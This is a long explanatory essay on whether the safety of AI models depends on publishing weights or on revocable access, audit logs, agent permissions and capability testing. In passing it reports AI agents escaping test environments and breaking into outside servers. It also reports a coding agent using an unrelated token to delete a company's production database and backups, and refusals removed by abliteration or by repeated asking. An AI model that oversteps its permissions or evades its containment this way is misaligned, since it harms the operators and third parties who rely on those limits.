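# Open and closed AI models: whether safety depends on published weights or on revocable access, audit logs and verifiable deployment

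## Open weights, closed weights and the three layers of control

Companies that build large AI models let other people use them in two main ways. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or DeepSeek's R1, is published as a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone can download, run and change. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the file and sells access to the model over the internet.

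People who work on AI safety disagree about how much safety depends on whether a model's weights are published. Some consider publication the decisive step, because nobody can take a published file back. Others care more about whether someone can cut off a user while the model is in use, whether anyone keeps a record, and whether an outsider can check which model is running. Keeping the weights private does not guarantee any of these controls, and publishing them does not always rule them out. A third view is that every model, open or closed, should be judged by what it can do in tests.

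### What a developer publishes

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that software adjusts, a little at a time, during training until the model's outputs improve. Afterwards they stay fixed, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them on whatever the user has typed. Training is the expensive part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, estimates that it costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Anyone who has the weights has the product of that spending, and can copy the file, run it, and train it further on their own examples, which engineers call fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, but it can also undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

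*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires an open-weight release to include the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The training data and training code can stay private, and usually do.

For that reason most of these releases are not open source, although people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has an Open Source AI Definition. To meet it, a developer must also publish the training code and describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must be free to use the result for any purpose without asking permission. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open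 releases in September 2026 and found that none met the data requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Licences can also make a model less than fully open. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 under its own terms. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Whether the model is labelled open matters little for safety, though. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model, and that someone can remove its refusals without seeing the original training data.

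Someone who can download an open-weight model may not have the hardware to run it. The file for Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up of 64 or more specialised chips for serving it. Few people own such hardware, so most of those who want to use an open-weight model of this size will reach it through a host, as users of closed models do.

In hosted access, the model runs on someone else's servers. The user sends text and receives text back through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The user has no access to the weights and cannot see what else is behind the interface, which may include input and output filters or more than one model. Hosted access is the only way to use closed models, but it is also available for open-weight models. Moonshot, for example,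 sells K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API alongside the free download.

### From internal use to full publication

Several arrangements lie between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it. One is staged release, which OpenAI used in 2019 for its language model GPT-2. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. Approved users reached it through a web page or an API, and OpenAI set rules on what they could build. It allowed keyword extraction, banned spam, and reviewed tools for writing social media posts case by case.

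*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named a general method for sharing AI models and treated GPT-3 as an early example. A model is both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool but keeps the information. This requires limits on who may use the model, for what and how often, as well as some protection against users who would alter or rebuild the model to escape those limits.

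Shevlane doubted that developers could get the same result by publishing some parts of a system and holding back others. Microsoft researchers had tried this with the chatbot DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they published the model without the final piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane put GPT-2 in the same category because OpenAI had chosen which sizes to share but could not control what people did with them afterwards.

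*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks six release options from closed to open: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases make a model easier for outsiders to audit and study, but make its risks harder for the developer to control. More closed releases concentrate power in a few rich companies. Bengio and colleagues use a later version of this scale. It starts with models that no outsider can use, such as Google's Flamingo, followed by models available only through a particular application (Midjourney), through an API (Claude 4), or through an API that also allows fine-tuning (GPT-5). The most open categories are models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 4, and the few releases that also include data and code.

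Some steps toward openness are larger than others. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) draws a red line at the point where the weights become public. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down on copies that other people hold. Some developers stop well short of this line. According to Zhang, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

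A model's weights can also become public by accident. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Moonshot deliberately waited the same 12 days between opening K3.1 Pro to API customers on 23 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 4 November.

### Three layers of permission

"Access to a model" can mean three different things, and a different party controls each.

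The most basic layer of control is possession of the weights. The developer decides who has them until it publishes them, after which nobody, including the developer, can revoke possession. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Some of its authors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, so this criticism does not come only from competitors of open-weight developers.

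Takedowns and licences are partial remedies. Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, can remove a file, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual users but not a determined person who finds a copy elsewhere. A licence can forbid certain uses, but enforcing it is harder. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits. Attackers can also steal weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

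The next layer is access to a hosted model, which the host controls. For a closed model, the host is the developer or a cloud company working with it. It can close one customer's account, slow down another's, or withdraw the model from everyone. aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, applications that relied on them had to move to another model or stop working. For an open-weight model, any company with enough hardware can be the host. Each host can ban a user from its own service, but the user can go to a competitor or, with enough money, run the model privately. An organisation that runs the model privately becomes its operator, and no outside host can switch it off.

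The remaining layer is what a running model may do with tools and data. It matters most for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, creating files, acting on websites or handing tasks to other agents. To do this, an agent needs permissions such as a password, a key to a database, or the right to send email or run code. The operator can grant and revoke some of these, and whoever owns the database or mail server controls the others. A hospital that has let an agent read its records can cancel the agent's login whether the model is open or closed, though this does not recover records the agent has already copied. The developer of the weights can grant or revoke permissions only if it is also the operator.

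Publishing the weights therefore ends control over possession and weakens control over hosting, but third parties keep control over their own systems. How much protection that gives depends on the harm. A bank can still refuse an AI agent's instruction to move money, but someone who wants a recipe for a nerve agent needs only text, and can ask a locally run model for it without anyone's permission.

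### Publication and control can come apart

Whether a model is open or closed does not determine whether it is controlled, and there are real cases of all four combinations. Three of the examples below come from CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, including one that involves "abliteration", which alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

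| | Controls in force | Controls absent or ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights withheld** | Anthropic banned accounts that were misusing Claude. | OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face. |
| **Weights published** | Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API, where it meters and bills each customer's use. | Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". |

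Two of these entries need a caveat. The OpenAI entry rests only on the fact that the break-in happened despite whatever limits the company had placed on its agents. The Moonshot entry is the weakest of the four. A company that charges by the amount of text must track how much each customer sends, and it can refuse to serve a customer, but these controls don't apply to anyone who downloads the same weights instead of going through Moonshot.

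The table's rows and columns also describe different things, since one concerns the model and the other its deployment. If a model's weights are public, they are public for every copy, but controls can be in force for one copy and absent for another.

### Audit logs and attestation

An audit log records who used a system, when, and what the system did, so that others can review it later. Hosts can easily keep one because every request passes through their servers, and Solaiman lists the ability to track users and watch for risky behaviour as an advantage of API access. Once a model runs on other people's machines, the developer can no longer see how it is used or, as Tse and colleagues add, trace a particular misuse to its source. The operator can still keep a log, and a bank or hospital running an open-weight model may have good reasons to, but the operator can also switch it off or edit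 it afterwards. If the log is tamper-evident, anyone who checks it can detect later changes, but not events that the operator never recorded. Either kind of log protects people only if someone reviews it.

Attestation lets a distant party check which software a machine is running, using a statement signed by the machine's hardware. Without it, a user of a hosted model normally has to trust the host about what is running, because the user would see only the answers even if the host swapped in a cheaper model or turned off a filter. Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that shields code and data even from the machine's owner. In principle, a regulator could use attestation to confirm that a company is serving the same model that evaluators tested, with the same safeguards, without the company having to reveal the weights. A deployment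 that outsiders can check in this way is verifiable. Open-weight and closed models can both run on such hardware, but only if the operator chooses to use it or someone with authority over the operator requires it.

### The position in late 2026

The strongest models are closed. On 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the engineer Sebastian Raschka's ranking with a score of 368, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, also Chinese, was the leading open-weight model in offensive and defensive computer security in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models about four months behind the closed frontier overall in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in computer security in October.

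## The case that publishing the weights is the decisive step

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that a closed developer can supervise today may soon be in a file that anyone can download. Some people who work on AI safety think that download matters most, because nobody can reverse it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave a short version of their case in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 with its tests of models' hacking skills. The Institute wrote that once the weights are public, the developer's options for stopping misuse, repairing safeguards and withdrawing the model "are lost permanently".

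The Institute praised open weights for letting organisations keep their data private and build on a model that no provider can change or retire, and some of its own researchers need them for their work. It worried specifically about models with dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking. Publishing the weights of such a model creates a risk of misuse that lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy.

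### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have rolled back gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it.

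Companies that build an open-weight model into their own products also inherit its flaws, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and the developer cannot make them apply a fix. An earlier post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, suggested that the developer could end downloads and also release a safer replacement so that the old model falls out of use sooner. Both steps would help with ordinary users, but someone who wanted the model because of its flaw has no reason to switch.

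The developer also can no longer monitor how people use the model, though Tse and colleagues describe some partial substitutes. A developer can build a watermark into the model's text, or a fingerprint into the weights so that investigators can trace a modified version back to the original. It can also study abuse of similar hosted models and guess that people are doing the same with the downloaded ones. These methods can reveal a type of misuse, but not what a particular person is doing on a private machine.

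Anyone who runs a model from published weights can also remove its safeguards. Filters on the model's input and output are separate programs, which they can leave out. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo trained refusals in any model, so a developer can at most make the work tedious. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, the Security Institute's testers got it to comply without fine-tuning, by asking again a few times.

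Some of the harm is already happening. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

A published model can also become more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it. Without the developer's knowledge, other people can compress it to run on cheaper hardware, combine it with other models, or put it inside an agent with access to tools, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against publishing the weights of the most capable systems. A safety test before release covers the model as it was at the time, with the tools the testers had.

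### The value of waiting

These losses matter because a developer has to decide whether to release a model before it knows everything about it. Suppose a company is unsure whether its new model could help someone make a weapon. If it keeps the weights and the model turns out to be harmless, it has delayed the benefits by some months and can still publish. But it can't recall published weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. Waiting keeps both options open, which is more valuable the less the company knows about the model.

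Zhang concludes that because release is irreversible, everything a developer does beforehand is more important. Özcan and colleagues, who otherwise favour opening models in stages, draw the stricter conclusion that a developer must not release a model at all if it cannot do so safely.

This reasoning is sound, but it makes publication the decisive step only for models capable enough to be dangerous. The release of GPT-2 is also irreversible, but that does not matter because the model is harmless. Waiting to publish also has drawbacks. A hospital or university that would have used the open model has to do without it, or pay for a closed one and send its data elsewhere. Waiting may also make a difference only briefly, because a competitor can publish a model that does the same things.

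Judging releases one at a time can also miss their combined risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that each new open model may add only a little risk to what is already available, while a long series of them adds a lot. If a government decided after the tenth release that the total risk had become too high, it could block further releases but could not take back the ten already published.

### Attack and defence in biology

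In a July 2026 company post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two fears about powerful AI. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. He thinks publishing weights makes no difference to this risk, since the most dangerous model might be one a state trains in secret. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they do things their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of these harms, for much the same reasons as the Security Institute.

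Amodei was replying to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI also signed. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that publishing weights makes such models available to many more people. Amodei doubts that this generally favours defenders, and biology is his main example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using materials that are easy to get. He argues that defending a population against that virus would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

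Amodei argues more fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the people able to release a plague have so far rarely wanted to. Doing so takes something like a doctorate in molecular biology, and people who have one usually have careers and a lot to lose. A strong enough model would give the same ability to an angry person with no training. Amodei worries less about a model supplying isolated facts than about one guiding someone through the whole process over weeks or months, solving each problem as it comes up, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

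Defence is slower because a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of others. Amodei hopes better technology will change this balance. Until it does, he expects protection to come mostly from safeguards that prevent attacks.

If he is right, irreversibility matters more in biology than elsewhere. The harm from a dangerous model depends partly on how long people can misuse it. A host can block misusers once it notices them, but people can keep misusing a published model until the rest of the world has a defence. For a software flaw, it may take only a few days or weeks to write and install a repair, so a published model that can exploit the flaw soon loses some of its value to attackers. A defence against a new virus could take years, and anyone with a copy of the model could keep trying throughout that time.

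Amodei is more hopeful about computer security, where he thinks defenders might keep up if they invest enough. One incident supports the letter's side here. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's investigators found that Claude's guardrails blocked their work, apparently because it looked like an attack, and they used open-weight models for part of the investigation, CBS News reported. The Security Institute still counts hacking among the abilities that make publication risky. It regards the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

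The evidence for the biological claim is thin. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but they also expect AI to speed up drug development and early detection of outbreaks. Amodei presents his view as at least as likely as the opposite, and wants testing before release to settle the question. Researchers can measure how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory, but testing a model can't show how quickly a health service could vaccinate a country, so it can settle only half of the question.

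Someone trying to make a virus also faces obstacles that have nothing to do with the weights. Companies that make DNA to order could refuse to supply dangerous sequences, but at present they often don't. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He supports compulsory screening, though as an addition to safeguards on models. The objection he takes most seriously is that few people want to kill at random, and those who do may lack the patience for months of laboratory work. He would not rely on that, since one person with both the motive and the patience would be enough.

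### Closed models can fail too

A developer has to keep its model's weights private to control the model, but keeping them private does not guarantee control. The letter's signatories object that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect."

Anthropic's own records support the point about misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude to prepare phishing emails, sort stolen data, and rebuild its malware whenever security software recognised it. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says it disrupted all the operations it describes, but by then these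 attackers had already taken a lot of data.

Anthropic also warns investors about such failures in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Its filters and monitoring "may be circumvented, outdated or inadvertently disabled", in the words of NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also fears theft by intruders working for foreign states and by people who might take a job there under a false name. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation.

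People who favour withholding weights reply that all of this takes more effort than downloading published weights. A thief has to break into a well-defended company. Industrial-scale distillation takes a lot of computing power and, in Amodei's estimate, has brought Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Someone who misuses a hosted model has to get past its safeguards and can lose the account at any time.

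This is a good reply where the danger comes from individuals with little skill or money, the people Amodei fears most in biology. (They would also have trouble running the largest open models, unless they found a careless host.) It is much weaker against a government that has the resources to steal the weights. A single thief who posted the weights online would also give everyone else the same access as if the developer had published them, except that the developer would have had no chance to prepare the model for release.

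### Commercial interests and the question of a ban

Someone can believe that publishing the weights is the decisive step without supporting a ban on it. Amodei says that Anthropic has never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He also opposes stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely attackers. He prefers mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

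Not all of his critics are reassured. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and support limited to harmless models might then exclude the best ones. The post also says most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on a ban.

Anthropic also has money at stake. "Substantially all" of its revenue comes from its AI tools, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Critics accuse the company of talking down open weights to protect itself from cheaper competitors, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports. It therefore matters that organizations with different interests make the same claims. One is the Security Institute,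 which has no model to sell. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which do business with users of open models, write in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). But the two companies disagree with Amodei about how much this determines the risk, which they think also depends on what people use a model for and on the safeguards its operator puts around it.

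## The case that controls matter more than whether weights are public

Many companies and some researchers go further than Microsoft and NVIDIA, arguing that the system around a model matters more for safety than whether its weights are public. On this view, closed models are not safe by default, and an organisation running an open-weight model can restrict it as tightly as a closed developer could.

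### The open letter of July 2026

The industry made its case in a letter Microsoft published on 24 July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories that day, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI and Google signed later, and by 3 August the total had passed 270, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

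US lawmakers, alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, had just proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was also considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open weights. He called such limits a reasonable concern after what had happened to Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model affected by the June shutdown.

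The letter's complaint that closed models can fail unnoticed has some support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face. Outsiders learned the details afterwards from the company's own report.

The signatories add that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". If thousands of hospitals and banks use one provider, an outage or a stolen key there can affect all of them at once. With open weights, each could run its own copy or switch to another host, but a flaw in the weights would be in every copy.

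The letter also argues that outside scrutiny makes models safer, as it has with open-source software. Anyone can study an open model, find its weaknesses and work on safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model decides which outsiders can study it and what they see. The comparison works better for finding flaws than for fixing them. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can usually correct the faulty lines, but someone who finds that a model will help with an attack has no such lines to correct and has to retrain the model or put a filter around it.

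The letter gives no studies or figures for its safety claims, and many signatories would profit from open weights. NVIDIA sells chips, and many small AI builders would need them everywhere, as Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out. Meta's open models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business. OpenAI signed the letter, which defends distillation, although it had earlier accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models in breach of its terms. The newspaper also criticises Anthropic, saying its preferred remedies favour companies that already own a lot of computing power.

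### Concentrated power

Elizabeth Seger, who works on AI governance at the Tony Blair Institute think tank, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review). This argument does not depend on open models being harder to misuse.

If people come to need AI for their work, health care and government, whoever controls access to it can set the price, forbid certain uses and cut people off. On this argument, revocation, which advocates of closed weights count as a safeguard, is also a power over everyone who depends on the model, since it can be used against a newspaper as well as a criminal. A company's leaders may intend to use that power well, but "good intentions are not a governance system", as Konwinski (2026) writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*.

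Governments have the same worry about foreign suppliers. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model because it wanted to own the adapted version, according to a paper from the Tony Blair Institute.

Publishing weights spreads this power less widely than it may seem. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that a frontier model is useful only to someone who also has computing hardware and energy, which are privately owned. Still, several hosts can offer the same open model, so a customer who has a dispute with one can move to another without changing models.

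Amodei also fears concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of an authoritarian state. Seger's argument is about who controls access to AI in ordinary life. It gives a strong reason to want open models but doesn't show that they are safe from misuse, so someone who accepts it still has to weigh that danger against the danger of concentrated power.

### What surrounds the model

Raffi Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he imagines two developers who use the same open model, one to build a telephone scam and the other a nurses' advice line. The weights are identical, but the applications differ in the software around the model, often called a harness, which determines what each application can access, remember and do.

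EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), a blog post, turns this idea into a formula, which its author worked out in a chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

Operational risk ∝ (reasoning × tools × authority × connectivity × persistence × scale) ÷ (containment × monitoring × policy enforcement)

The top line describes how much harm a system could do. Authority is what the system allows the model to do, and persistence is how long the model can keep going. The bottom line describes how well the operator restrains it. Because the terms multiply, a model that is brilliant at hacking but has no network connection can do little damage to other people's computers, while a mediocre one with an administrator's password can do a lot.

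This is a sketch, and nobody has measured its terms. It also fits agents much better than it fits advice, because it gives a risk of zero for a model with no tools or authority, even though that model's text might help someone make a poison.

The post's best evidence is OpenAI's finding that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" under the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) of ordinary ChatGPT. The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in lacked many of those guardrails. So a model's surroundings can greatly change its behaviour. But the figure measures how often a model tries to break in, and the remaining attempts could still succeed, and the post calls models "the source of the hazard".

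### Permissions for agents

An organisation that wants to restrict an agent can adapt methods websites already use. When someone lets a calendar application read their airline bookings, they usually approve the request without sharing their airline password. The application then receives a token, a digital pass that states what it may do and for how long. OAuth is the standard for this.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to AI agents. One token identifies the user and another the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and carries the user's digital signature. It can list the limits on the agent's task, an expiry time and an address where other services can check whether the user has revoked it. A bank or booking site checks these before doing what the agent asks. Organisations can use the scheme with a vendor's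 model or one they host themselves.

Least privilege is the rule that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it at several levels. Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent should see the payment tool but not the payroll tool, and should be able to use the payment tool only at the step where payment is due. The system should also check the recipient and the amount, and hide other suppliers' bank details. If the agent asks a second agent to check the invoice, the second agent should not be able to pay anyone. A general spending limit would not be enough, because under the $500 cap that *Beyond OAuth* (2026) uses as an example, an agent could still pay $400 to the wrong person.

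Agents do not reliably limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases. Something outside the model therefore has to enforce the limits. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) points out that if the model controls access, a hijacked model will grant it. Some systems also keep credentials away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe one in which a separate program holds the credentials, checks that the user has approved the exact operation, and then carries it out.

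Asking a person to approve every step is safe only in theory, because people soon start clicking "yes" without reading. South and colleagues suggest fixed rules for routine actions and human approval for rare or sensitive ones. Revocation can fail too. Zhou and Zhang point out that a message may already be in a queue when the user withdraws approval, and that a second agent may carry on after the first has changed its plan.

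The operator can keep its own log of all this and trace each action to the person who authorised it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares such outside controls to traffic lights and speed cameras, and training the model to behave well to teaching people to drive. Some of its proposals, such as common identity documents for agents, need wide adoption to be of much use. Others, such as a way to undo an agent's mistakes, would help a company that adopted them alone. The tools for detecting and repairing harm are still less mature than the rest, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

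### A cooperative operator

These controls work best when the operator wants them to work and the danger is a mistake or an outsider who tricks the model. South and colleagues note that even a tricked or misaligned model can do only what its permissions allow.

In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using a coding agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. During a routine task the agent deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

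The agent had run into a problem with its login details in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it searched PocketOS's code and used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes* adds that the token had been created for managing web domains, and that Railway still accepted it for deleting data without asking anyone to confirm.

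Several ordinary controls could have prevented this data loss. Railway would have refused the deletion if the token had worked only for domains. The agent could not have picked up the token if a separate program had held it. A person could have rejected the deletion at an approval step, and backups under a different login would have survived.

PocketOS could have used all these controls with an open model on its own servers, and an open model without them could have deleted the same data. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the deletion. Anthropic could have closed the account, but not in the nine seconds the deletion took.

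The case shows the harm that missing controls can cause. It is harder to establish how well controls work against a model that is good at hacking. Permissions protect people only if the model can't break the software that enforces them, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment even though OpenAI was also a cooperative operator.

### A hostile operator

A gang could download an open model and run Krikorian's telephone scam on rented hardware, without filters or logs. It could even adopt the whole delegation scheme and give its agent a properly signed, narrowly scoped token to phone pensioners and ask for their savings. None of the controls in the previous example would stop the gang, because they all depend on an operator who wants to prevent harm.

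Investigators would also have less evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive content where a suspicious agent will read it, so that the company serving the model can search its records for the account behind the agent. If the gang runs the model itself, no company has those records. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a legal identity to an agent's internet phone calls, but the gang would have good reason to avoid a phone service that required it. Chan and colleagues also warn that certifying cloud companies may achieve little if many people modify and run their own agents.

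The remaining controls belong to other people, such as phone companies, which can block a fraud gang's numbers, and banks, which can delay suspicious transfers. These controls may stop a good deal of fraud, but not harm that needs only text.

The developer of a closed model could at least close the gang's account. Krikorian replies that revocation is a contract term, so it applies only to a company's own customers, and that the attackers Amodei worries about were never customers. This is too strong, since Anthropic's own records describe spies and extortionists who used Claude, some of them with a stolen key. He is more convincing when he says that most of the companies publishing the strongest open models are beyond the US government's reach, so no single American control could stop a gang willing to use one of those models.

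In his reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He doesn't accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and he still thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. Both a hospital and a gang can obtain a published model, and the hospital's restrictions on its own copy don't affect the gang's unrestricted one.

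The two sides also disagree about when to act. The protections proposed in the letter would respond to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is riskier with published weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them once harm is found.

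## The case for judging models by tested capability, and where current rules draw the line

Amodei's call for tests before release fits a third view, whose supporters would test every sufficiently capable model and use the results to decide how its developer may share it. They do not want to rank open models, closed models or the controls around them in advance. Under this approach, a developer could publish a weak model freely but might have to hold back a dangerous one, even if it planned to keep the weights private and sell access.

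During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because an outside testing firm had set up the test incorrectly, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that it makes no sense to exempt the new version from testing because of that business decision. He adds that the open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

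### Marginal risk

A test score means little without a baseline, because a model that explains how to grow a bacterium may add nothing to what a textbook offers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes measuring marginal risk, which is how much open models increase the danger of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search.

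Their method has six steps, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024):

1. Specify the threat, including who might misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that exist already.
4. Present evidence of how much risk publishing the weights would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
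6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk, the harm a model adds. They thought this explained much of the disagreement over open models, because researchers had covered different steps in assessing risk and made different assumptions. For example, one team might show that a model writes convincing scam emails, and another that spam filters catch most of them. Both could be right without having shown how much harm the model adds.

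### OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI used this kind of comparison before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help, which they could not get otherwise, towards making a known biological threat.

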